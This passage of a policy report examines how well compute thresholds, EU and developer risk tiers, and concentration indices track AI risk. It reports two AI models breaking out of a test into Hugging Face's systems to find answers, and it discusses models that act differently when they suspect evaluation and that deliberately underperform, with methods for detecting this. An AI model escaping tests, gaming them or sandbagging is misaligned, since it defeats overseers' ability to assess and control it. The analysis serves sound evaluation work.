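Heim and Koessler also list compute's link with cost as an advantage. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. A compute threshold therefore exempts universities and most start-ups without a separate test of size. A legislator who wants to leave small firms alone may be glad that the indicator partly tracks budgets, but has to accept that the threshold then serves two purposes: identifying dangerous models and exempting small firms. A dangerous model from a small firm is a failure only for the first purpose.

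The evidence for the first inference, from compute to capability, is good. Among the base models that Ren and colleagues studied, the correlation between compute and general capability was 0.965. The second inference, from capability to harm, has been tested much less.

### The case against

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Sara Hooker, 2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed threshold. For example, Hooker notes that Llama 3 8B (2024) outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B (2023). Applying the formula above to their published sizes and training data gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so the better model used less than a fifth of the compute.

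A pair like this shows that compute can rank two models in the wrong order, but a correlation can hold overall despite many such pairs. Because the two models came out in different years, they are good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that compute fails to distinguish models released around the same time.

Heim and Koessler reply to the general objection that they want the threshold only as a first screen to pick out models for closer examination, which would then guide the choice of safety measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts at the governor's request, takes a middle position. It describes compute as the most attractive cost-based metric but says regulators should combine it with other metrics for most purposes.

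The EU's law partly protects against both kinds of error. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But providers have no duty to announce models below the threshold, so the Commission can use this power only if someone has already noticed the model. SB 53 gives California no comparable power over individual models, though the state must review the law's definitions every year.

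Hooker also recommends thresholds that change over time, such as one that flags the top few percent of models by compute. This would suit the EU's target, which rises as the most advanced models improve, but it would suit California's poorly, because a model that can help to kill 50 people doesn't become safer when bigger models are built.

### Better training methods

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If the need falls threefold a year, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP takes

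10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

two years later. A model that would have triggered the EU's duties in the first year then passes well below the line with its abilities unchanged.

Threefold is close to what Epoch AI found in a 2024 analysis of language models, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months). After two years, the same capability could therefore need between 3.6 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This eightfold range means a regulator can't set a schedule for lowering the threshold with much confidence.

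Progress may also have sped up since then. In November 2026 OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, roughly seven times as fast. More compute and better methods both reduce loss, so the figure doesn't isolate efficiency. But a staff member at METR, the research group that published the calculation, thinks that gains in compute efficiency explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

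Training efficiency differs between companies as well as between years. If two developers release equally capable models in the same month, one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the other with 2 × 10^26, California's threshold covers only the second. Among equally capable models, whether one crosses the threshold depends on how efficiently its developer trains, so the most skilled developers get the least attention.

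### Models that don't work with language

In 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a biotechnology start-up, trained ESM3, a model that designs proteins, with about 10^24 FLOP. Its developers used it to make a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. They thought misuse was plausible enough that they trained the openly released version without sequences unique to viruses or others on an official US list of dangerous agents and toxins.

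ESM3 used a tenth as much compute as the EU's threshold and a hundredth as much as California's. It shows that a protein model can be among the most capable of its kind with an amount of compute that would be unremarkable for a chatbot. Using a single threshold for both assumes that a given amount of compute means the same thing for each, and tests of measurement invariance check that assumption. Nobody has shown that ESM3 gives an attacker much help, so it isn't an example of a dangerous model that the thresholds missed.

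President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate, lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3's training compute was ten times that threshold. In the EU, a lower threshold alone would probably not bring such models under the rules on systemic risk, which apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

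### Capability gained outside the count

A model can also become more useful to an attacker after its training ends. Take one that finds a working way into a computer system on 5% of its attempts. If its user can afford 50 attempts and can check automatically which of them worked, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

The training count is the same whether a user tries once or 50 times. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences. These assumptions are more realistic for an attack on a copy of some software than for an attack on a guarded network.

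In *distillation*, a small model learns from the output of a large one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion generated by a model with 100 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the 1 trillion tokens adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The total, 5 × 10^23 FLOP, is a twentieth of the EU's threshold. It excludes the compute used to train the large model, perhaps 10^26 FLOP.

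New York's legislature tried to address this gap in the RAISE Act. As first passed in June 2025, the act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation had cost more than $5 million in computing. The small model in the example would have cost well under $1 million at the prices above, so that clause would not have covered it either.

### What goes into the training data

A regulator who checks only training compute can miss differences in dangerous abilities that come from the choice of training data. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model with the same amount of compute but leaves material about cyberattacks out of the second version's training data. The first version scores 90% on a hacking test and the second scores 80%, so the second fails twice as many tasks.

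How much that matters depends on the score of the developer's previous model, which was trained with far less compute. If that model scored 40%, the filtering undid only a fifth of the gain since then, and a screen that flagged both versions for a cyberattack test would be right both times. If it scored 78%, the filtering undid most of the gain, and the compute count would be a poor guide to which of the developer's models needed the test.

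### The dispute of late 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with considerably less. The models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by itself could miss capable models.

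backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that the largest Claude models did exceed 10^26. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough. But the duties for each frontier model, such as publishing a report at release, would not apply to its models below the threshold.

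This is the most informative evidence so far about what the count tracks at the frontier. Anthropic is one of the richest developers, so its models should be far above the line if compute followed budgets. The models that advanced the frontier should also be above it if compute closely followed capability. Part of the explanation may be that the count covers the work that went into one model but leaves out the experiments that taught the developer how to train it. Epoch AI has estimated that final training runs made up only a minority of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from one company. Most large developers keep their figures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is typical or, as it believes, unusually efficient.

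McCandlish also blamed reliance on the compute line for the law's failure to cover a serious incident. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. A California Assembly committee, citing Politico, reported 17,600 hacking actions in five days. But the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 defines reportable incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic harm. If the break-in fell outside the law because nobody was hurt, a lower compute line would not have made it reportable. McCandlish's explanation is also hard to check, since Anthropic can't see OpenAI's training figures.

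The two explanations call for different amendments. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, a state report recommended wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Wider reporting would cover a break-in that hurts nobody, wherever the compute threshold is set. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with legislators on the recommendations in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

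Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. Falling compute needs don't fully explain a tenfold cut so soon. If those needs fall threefold a year, a threshold that was right when California adopted SB 53 in September 2025 should have dropped to about 4 × 10^25 by June 2026. Either efficiency has improved much faster than that or 10^26 was too high to begin with.

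David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10^25 would catch less capable models and burden smaller firms, which can't absorb the cost as easily as leading laboratories can. McCandlish's disclosure weakens the comparison with leading models that EconoTimes also reported. If some frontier models used less than 10^26, the proposed threshold is less than a factor of ten below them, not a factor of a hundred. The objection about small firms depends on how the rule defines a large firm. With a revenue test like California's, most of the firms Sacks has in mind would be exempt. Without one, the threshold would apply to any company able to spend roughly $14 million on compute for a single model.

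Both sides have an interest in the outcome. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because a company that trains efficiently has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though Anthropic could also afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival.

### Would pretraining loss do better?

When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures, he proposed that laboratories use loss, along with other measurements, to set limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects the efficiency of a developer's methods and the quality of its data as well as its compute, so limits based on loss don't favor efficient developers the way compute thresholds do.

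Loss is also an incomplete measure because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also push developers toward reinforcement learning. The legal compute counts include that stage, but they measure only how much computing it took, not what the model learned.

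Regulators would also find it hard to compare loss between companies. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own code, which other developers don't have. A shared test set would solve that problem until a developer trained a model on it. Loss also isn't known before training, so a law that used it would still need something like a compute count for developers to know in advance that they might be covered.

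### Forty models

Suppose experts have tested all 40 models released in a year and found 10 of them dangerous. A regulator then checks which models are above a compute threshold and which come from companies above a revenue threshold. The numbers are invented.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Above both lines | 4 | 6 |
| Above the compute line only | 2 | 2 |
| Above the revenue line only | 1 | 5 |
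| Below both lines | 3 | 17 |

The compute line flags 14 models, 6 of them dangerous. It misses 4 of the 10 dangerous models (40%) and wrongly flags 8 of the 30 harmless ones (27%). Choosing 14 models at random would catch 3.5 dangerous ones on average, and at least 6 about 6% of the time, so the line's advantage could be luck. The 95% interval for the share of dangerous models it catches is 26% to 88%.

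Other rules give these results:

| Rule | Flagged | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 14 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Revenue | 16 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Both compute and revenue | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Either compute or revenue | 20 | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| Compute, or a high score on a cheap test | 20 | 9 | 1 | 11 |

The revenue line is worse than the compute line on both counts, and it adds almost nothing once compute is known. Among models below the compute line, 1 of the 6 from the richer companies is dangerous, nearly the same proportion as the 3 in 20 from the others. Compute does add information once revenue is known. Among the richer companies' models, 4 of the 10 above the compute line are dangerous, compared with 1 of the 6 below it. With so few models in each group, a single new test result could change these comparisons.

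Requiring both conditions, as California does for its fuller duties, gives the fewest false alarms and the most misses. Accepting either condition catches one more dangerous model than compute alone but adds five false alarms. That tradeoff is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than five times as bad as testing a harmless one, which is surely true for models that could help to kill 50 people. But the last rule in the table does better with the same number of expert tests. It assumes that the regulator runs a cheap automated test on the 26 models below the compute line and that the test picks out six, three of them dangerous. Those three might be a protein model, a distilled model and one trained on unusual data, and there is no reason to expect any of them to belong to a rich company.

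The same invented models can illustrate what Anthropic and Sacks disagree about. Suppose a compute threshold one-tenth of the original flags 25 models, 9 of them dangerous. It misses three fewer dangerous models than the original threshold but raises eight more false alarms. Suppose also that 15 of the 25 come from companies above the revenue threshold, and 5 of those 15 are dangerous. Exempting the smaller companies would then spare them six needless tests but miss another four dangerous models.

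## Checking risk tiers

Risk tiers are meant to rank systems by how dangerous they are, while a compute threshold only separates models into two groups. The EU's AI Act assigns tiers mostly by a system's intended use, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind assign them by what a model can do. Use-based tiers might measure different things instead of danger than capability-based tiers would, so the two kinds need different checks.

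### The EU's tiers after the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the EU AI Act's high-risk tier. One covers products, and safety components of products, that need an outside body's approval under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The other covers uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI, and minimal-risk systems have no mandatory duties.

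A 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the timetable. According to the law firm Cobalt, the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products on 2 August 2028, while the transparency duties still start on 2 August 2026. The amendment also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

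The new definition of a safety component is a more substantial change than Raposo (2026) suggests in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, which calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so systems that serve only convenience or performance don't count. A battery monitor could therefore be high-risk if its maker sells it as a way to prevent fires, but not if the maker sells the same software as a way to extend battery life.

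The provider's description of the purpose is thus an obvious rival variable. A post on the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) advises providers to coordinate their contracts and promotional materials so that a system doesn't become high-risk by accident. The new ban depends less on wording because it also covers systems that were not built to make such images, if they foreseeably and repeatably do so and lack adequate safeguards. An inspector can test for this by trying to make such an image with the system.

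Risk tiers might also be measuring economic sector instead of risk. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (appliedAI, 2023) classified 106 business systems under drafts of the law. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, compared with none of the 14 for marketing and sales. Hiring software can probably do more damage than advertising software, so this pattern is a fault only if the tier gives no information about risk beyond what the sector already gives.

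The last rival explanation is legal caution, which can push companies toward a higher or lower tier. appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk tier. But one estimate puts first-year compliance costs at €216,000 to €319,000 for a single product at a company with 50 employees. Providers can also exempt their own Annex III systems if they judge that these pose no significant risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that this invites "risk hacking", in which providers adjust their measurements to reach a lower tier.

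### Whether raters choose the same tier

If a system's risk tier depends on who assigns it, the tier can't be a good measure of the system's risk. A 2023 study by appliedAI classified 18% of the systems it examined as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere between 18% and 58%. The study did not report how often different people agreed on a system's tier.

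A larger study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the final law to 628 German start-ups. Five language models voted on each product's tier, and two experts reviewed the result. They could not classify 69 start-ups (11%), usually because public descriptions left out how customers would use the product. The sample and the method changed along with the law, so the drop from 40% to 11% doesn't prove that the law became clearer.

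Of the other 559 start-ups, 25.4% were high-risk. The institute contrasts this with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be. But the Commission was counting applications, while the institute gave each start-up the tier of its riskiest product, and the start-ups had about 3.9 products each. If 7% of products were high-risk, and products within a company were unrelated, the share of start-ups with at least one would be

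1 − 0.93^3.9 ≈ 25%.

Products from one company tend to be alike, so the real share of products is probably above 7%. Still, the two figures don't contradict each other.

The language models and the reviewers agreed on 501 of the 559 start-ups, or 89.6%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

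Given how often each side used each tier, they would agree by chance about 34.6% of the time, so kappa is (0.896 − 0.346) ÷ (1 − 0.346) ≈ 0.84. That would be excellent agreement if the reviewers had worked blind, but they saw the models' answers first. Almost all the disagreements were also in one direction: the models rated 49 start-ups high-risk that the reviewers considered low-risk, and never gave a lower rating to one the reviewers considered high-risk. The models may have overestimated risk, or the reviewers may have been more willing to lower a rating than to raise it.

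Kappa and similar statistics can also be very low when people mostly agree. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts checked facts that a software tool had extracted about two AI systems. They answered "yes" 62 times out of 72, yet the chance-corrected agreement was −0.03, because so few answers varied. A sample for testing agreement on tiers therefore needs plenty of systems from each tier. All five experts considered one of the systems, a hiring tool, high-risk. For the other, a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell. Two experts commented that its documentation lacked the information needed to apply the rule that decided the tier.

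News reports seem to contain even less of what a rater needs. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experts label 2,285 AI incidents, again after a language model had suggested answers. The experts' kappa was 0.74, but that figure covers all the labels, not just the risk tier. The researchers then trained language models on the experts' labels. Training raised the larger model's accuracy on whether a human or an AI caused the incident from 65% to 82%, but its accuracy on the AI Act tier fell from 53% to 51%. Apparently the model couldn't learn from news summaries how the experts chose a tier, perhaps because journalists rarely report a system's intended purpose.

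The people who will assign tiers in practice struggle too. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched or tracked 78 employees of one large company as they classified AI systems with an online questionnaire. Many found the term "safety component" hard to interpret, and several answered the questions on banned practices by imagining misuse instead of the intended use. In the main trial, 21 of 67 participants reported trouble with particular questions. The researchers did not check whether the resulting tiers were correct. The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) found that the choice between limited and minimal risk can depend on the keywords in a description.

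None of these studies had several people classify a large sample from scratch. A regulator could do it with 60 systems and three raters for each, none of whom sees a suggested answer. Half of the raters would get the full technical documentation, and the others would get only the public description. If agreement (kappa) were 0.8 with the documentation and 0.5 without it, missing information would be the main problem. If it were 0.5 in both groups, the main problem would be the law's wording. Each rater should also name the tier that seems most likely and the tier they would put on an official form, because the difference between the two measures legal caution.

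### Whether higher tiers show more harm

The Act sets no figure for how much more dangerous a higher tier should be. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk as a number, whereas aviation standards allow a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours.

The tiers are also not meant to rank systems perfectly by potential harm, because, as Gasiola and colleagues argue, the Act weighs that harm against the value of a system's purpose and the burden of regulating it. For example, the Act bans software that reads workers' emotions but allows it for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion may be just as great. They also note that legal scholars dispute whether limited risk is a separate level, and that a system can have both high-risk and transparency duties. A regulator should therefore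 expect a clear difference between the high-risk and minimal tiers, but be less sure where the limited tier belongs.

Incident records are the obvious data source for checking risk tiers. A June 2026 export of MIT's AI Incident Tracker gives an AI Act tier for 1,498 incidents and rates the severity of ten kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used it to study how severity varies within each kind of harm, but did not compare tiers. Anyone could now compare them, though the result would be weak evidence for several reasons.

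According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, a language model produced the labels from reports submitted by the public and experts. The same model assigned both tier and severity, so it may have rated harm as more severe when a system sounded high-risk (a method effect). Severity levels are comparable only within one kind of harm, according to the AI Incident Database, so an analyst can't rank a "severe" privacy breach against a "severe" injury. The data also exclude systems that caused no harm. If people report failures of minimal-risk systems only when the failures are dramatic, the lowest tier could show the most severe incidents.

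Incident counts also need a denominator. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35% of incidents in the high-risk tier and 3% in the prohibited one. The share of German start-ups in the high-risk tier, 25%, is a poor denominator for the 35%, because the incidents come from many countries and all kinds of organizations, and neither figure accounts for how many people use each system. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show that high-risk systems cause 1.4 times their share of incidents.

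A better check follows a random sample of systems from each tier for a year and audits all of them equally thoroughly, which also removes differences in reporting effort. Suppose that a regulator does this for 750 systems, with these invented results:

| Tier | Systems | Caused serious harm | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| Limited | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
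| High | 150 | 12 | 8.0% | 4.6% to 13.5% |

The rates are in the expected order, but the interval for the limited tier overlaps both of the others. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so the regulator should look at the differences directly. The high tier's rate is 6.0 points above the minimal tier's, with an interval from 1.4 to 10.6, so that difference is probably real. The high tier's rate is also 4.5 points above the limited tier's, but the interval for that difference, from −0.5 to 9.5, includes zero. The difference between the limited and minimal tiers is even less certain.

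A *trend test* uses all three tiers at once. It numbers them 0, 1 and 2 and checks whether harm rises with the number. If all 750 systems had the same risk, 27 would be expected to cause harm in the proportions 14.4, 7.2 and 5.4. The limited tier had 0.2 fewer than that and the high tier 6.6 more, so the statistic is

1 × (−0.2) + 2 × 6.6 = 13.0.

The trend's standard error is about 4.0, so the trend is 3.2 standard errors above zero. If the tiers were unrelated to harm, a trend that strong would occur only about once in 800 tries. The tiers as a whole therefore appear to be related to harm, but almost all of the trend comes from the high tier. To separate the high and limited tiers reliably at these rates, the regulator would need about 420 systems in each.

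The next step is to see whether the tier adds anything to the sector. Suppose the same 750 systems divide as follows:

| | High tier | Lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Health and transport | 11 of 100 (11%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| All other sectors | 1 of 50 (2%) | 9 of 540 (1.7%) |

Within each group of sectors, high-tier systems are hardly more harmful than lower-tier ones. The whole trend arises because two thirds of the high-tier systems are in health and transport. Inspectors could still use the tiers to pick the right industries, but the tiers wouldn't help them choose which hospital AI system to inspect.

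EU regulators have a good reason to collect this kind of data before December 2027, when providers of Annex III systems will have to reduce the risks of those systems. If the new duties work, high-risk systems may become safer than unregulated ones, and an ordering check would then make the tiers look wrong. Only data from before the duties begin can show how dangerous the systems were without them.

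### Systems on either side of a boundary

Risk usually changes gradually, so systems just above a boundary need not be much more dangerous than those just below it, but the feature that separates them should be related to risk. The appliedAI Institute describes software that plans workers' shifts, which may be low-risk if it uses predicted customer numbers but could easily become high-risk if it uses the employees' own characteristics. That boundary makes sense, because only software that uses employees' characteristics can treat two workers differently for a bad reason.

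The boundary between risk tiers is more doubtful for the battery monitor, since the software is identical on both sides. The regulator could test how much the description matters by giving 200 raters the same technical file, but telling half of them that the product "prevents overheating" and the other half that it "extends battery life". If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second call it high-risk, the wording accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points. The law tells raters to consider the provider's purpose, so they would be applying it correctly, and the result would be evidence against the tier as a measure of risk.

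Auditors should separately check whether the systems that providers exempt from the high-risk tier are safer than the ones they keep in it. Suppose auditors examine 100 hiring systems from each group and find serious faults in 18 of the high-risk systems and 16 of the exempted ones. The 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −8 to 12 points, so the auditors couldn't say that the exempted systems were safer. If they found serious faults in only 4 of the exempted systems, the providers' judgment would look much better. The auditors should choose the systems at random, because a provider that volunteers for an audit is probably confident about the result.

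### Developers' capability tiers

AI developers set tiers for their own models and promise stronger protections as the models become more capable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two tiers: "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability, which could open up new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is getting close to one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that a model needs once it passes certain capability thresholds. Version 3, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular reports in which the company argues for its estimate of each risk's size.

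In all three cases, the target is what a model could do by itself or help someone do. The way the developer tests the model influences that far more than a sector or a marketing text does.

*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's abilities, for example by writing better prompts, giving it tools or training it further on the task. Suppose a tier starts at a score of 50%, and a model scores 35% after a day of elicitation, 52% after a week and 62% after a month. The model's tier then depends on how long the testers worked, so developers should publish scores at several levels of effort. If the score is still rising when testing stops, it is a lower limit on what the model can do. Having a second team test the model separately with the same budget would show how much the score depends on the testers' skill.

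A capability tier may also reflect the strength of a model's safeguards. Because refusals can hide what a model knows, as they did on the WMDP benchmark, testers should judge capability on a version without safeguards, then test the released version to measure the remaining risk. A developer that improves its filters should report less remaining risk but the same capability tier. If the tier also falls, it was partly measuring the filters.

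### A tier that records uncertainty

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which include tighter security against theft of the model and filters for questions about weapons. The relevant threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could, but it activated the protections because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for its earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

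A risk tier that reflects evaluators' uncertainty as well as models' capability looks inaccurate when it is checked only against capability. Suppose the upper tier contains two models because they scored 70 and 74 on a weapons test, and three more that scored 40, 45 and 51 because the testers weren't sure how capable they were. The lower tier contains models that scored 38, 42 and 47. The scores in the two tiers overlap, and the model that scored 45 has stronger protections than the one that scored 47.

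There is a good case for designing it that way. Say that needless protections cost 1 unit and that going without necessary ones costs 20. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, protecting it is cheaper on average whenever

20*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means whenever *p* is above about 5%. Waiting for proof would mean waiting until *p* was close to 100%. The developer can also remove the protections later if better tests clear the model, but it can't take back a stolen one.

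The precautionary rule also gives developers a reason to test well, because a model stays in the upper tier until someone shows that it is safe. If models moved up only when someone proved that they were dangerous, a developer could keep a model in the lower tier by testing it less thoroughly. But under the precautionary rule, a developer could put every model in the upper tier and skip the expensive tests, and outsiders would then learn nothing about which models are the most dangerous.

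Publishing the reason along with the tier solves most of this. "Upper tier, capability shown" and "upper tier, capability not ruled out" can require the same protections, but researchers can analyze them separately. In the example, the models shown to have the capability average 72, those where it wasn't ruled out average about 45, and those in the lower tier average about 42. A reader can see that the tier worked as intended and that three models need better tests.

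### When the model suspects a test

Test results are useful only if a model behaves the same way outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. Test awareness is therefore a serious rival variable, because a good result may show that the model is well behaved or only that it behaves well when it thinks someone is checking.

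Suppose that testers run 500 scenarios and see no misbehavior. If all 500 were informative about ordinary use, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.6%. But if the model suspected a test in 480 of them, only 20 show what it does when it has no such suspicion. Twenty clean results are compatible with a rate of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

Even that figure depends on the 20 scenarios resembling real use, and their unusual simplicity may be why the model did not treat them as suspicious.

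A model can consider that a scenario might be a test without believing it, and may behave identically either way, so the 96% isn't proof that the model was pretending. Testers can check whether suspicion changes behavior by running each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names, and one without them. If the model misbehaves in 2% of 300 runs with the signs and 9% of 300 without them, the ordinary test, with its signs, understates the risk. Equal rates are reassuring only if the second version made the model less suspicious, so testers have to measure suspicion in both. The institute also found that models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning, which leaves testers less to read and makes suspicion harder to measure.

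The finding concerns tests of behavior, while most capability tiers depend on tests of ability. A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better than usual, but it can't score above its actual ability in chemistry, so the danger in an ability test is that it deliberately does worse. A biology score far below what the model's general capability predicts would be a warning sign, although removing biology from the training data would produce the same gap. Testers can distinguish the two cases by briefly training the model on a few similar tasks. A model that was holding back may recover most of the missing points after a handful of examples, whereas one that never learned the material will need much more training.

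If these checks leave the question open, the developer can't rule out the danger, just as Anthropic couldn't in May 2025. A precautionary rule then keeps the model in the upper tier, no matter how good its scores look.

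## Checking measures of concentration

Compute thresholds and risk tiers classify individual models and systems, while a concentration measure describes a whole market. A regulator therefore has to decide what belongs in the market before calculating concentration.

### The index and the edge of the market

The HHI is the sum of firms' squared percentage shares. It is 3,000 for four AI developers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales, 2,000 for five equal firms and 1,667 for six. Merging firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* points, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. US agencies presume harm from a merger that adds more than 100 points and either leaves the market highly concentrated (above 1,800) or, under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, creates a firm with more than 30% of the market. The firms can rebut the presumption with evidence.

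A merger of the two smallest developers would therefore add 400 points. But their lawyers might argue that customers could use ordinary software instead, which doubles the size of the market. The four shares fall to 20, 15, 10 and 5, and ten software firms with 5% each fill the other half. The index is now

20² + 15² + 10² + 5² + 10 × 5² = 1,000,

although no firm has changed. The same merger adds only 100 points, and the presumption disappears.

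The agencies settle arguments about how widely to define a market by asking whether a single owner of all the products in it would raise prices, in practice by 5%. If too many customers would switch to ordinary software, the market must be defined more widely. Nocke and Whinston (2022) note in *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* that this test can support quite narrow markets, sometimes containing only the merging firms' products. The test also requires evidence about how customers respond to prices, which is most of what the index is supposed to measure.

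### Four targets

In debates about AI, a concentration figure may stand for any of these targets:

- *Power to raise prices*: the market power that the HHI usually stands for.
- *Dependence on a single point of failure*: how much service would stop if one supplier did.
- *Reliance on similar models*: how often many users would get the same wrong answer.
- *Political or military power*: what a company or government could do to others with the AI it controls.

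Take ten developers with 10% of sales each. All ten rent computers from one cloud company, eight have built their products on the same underlying model, and six are American and four Chinese. The index depends on how the regulator groups them:

| Grouping | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ten at 10% | 1,000 |
| Cloud company | One at 100% | 10,000 |
| Underlying model | 80%, 10%, 10% | 6,600 |
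| Country | 60%, 40% | 5,200 |

A regulator who published only the first figure would be using evidence about prices to reassure people about outages. Averaging the four figures wouldn't help either, because the average of 5,700 doesn't describe any of them.

No single measure of concentration, however it is calculated, can track both developers' pricing power and users' exposure to shared mistakes, because some events move the two in opposite directions. If somebody releases an excellent free model and most of the world adopts it, developers lose much of their power to raise prices, but far more users are exposed to the same model's mistakes. The measure would have to fall to reflect the first change and rise to reflect the second.

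### Why economists distrust concentration as a measure of market power

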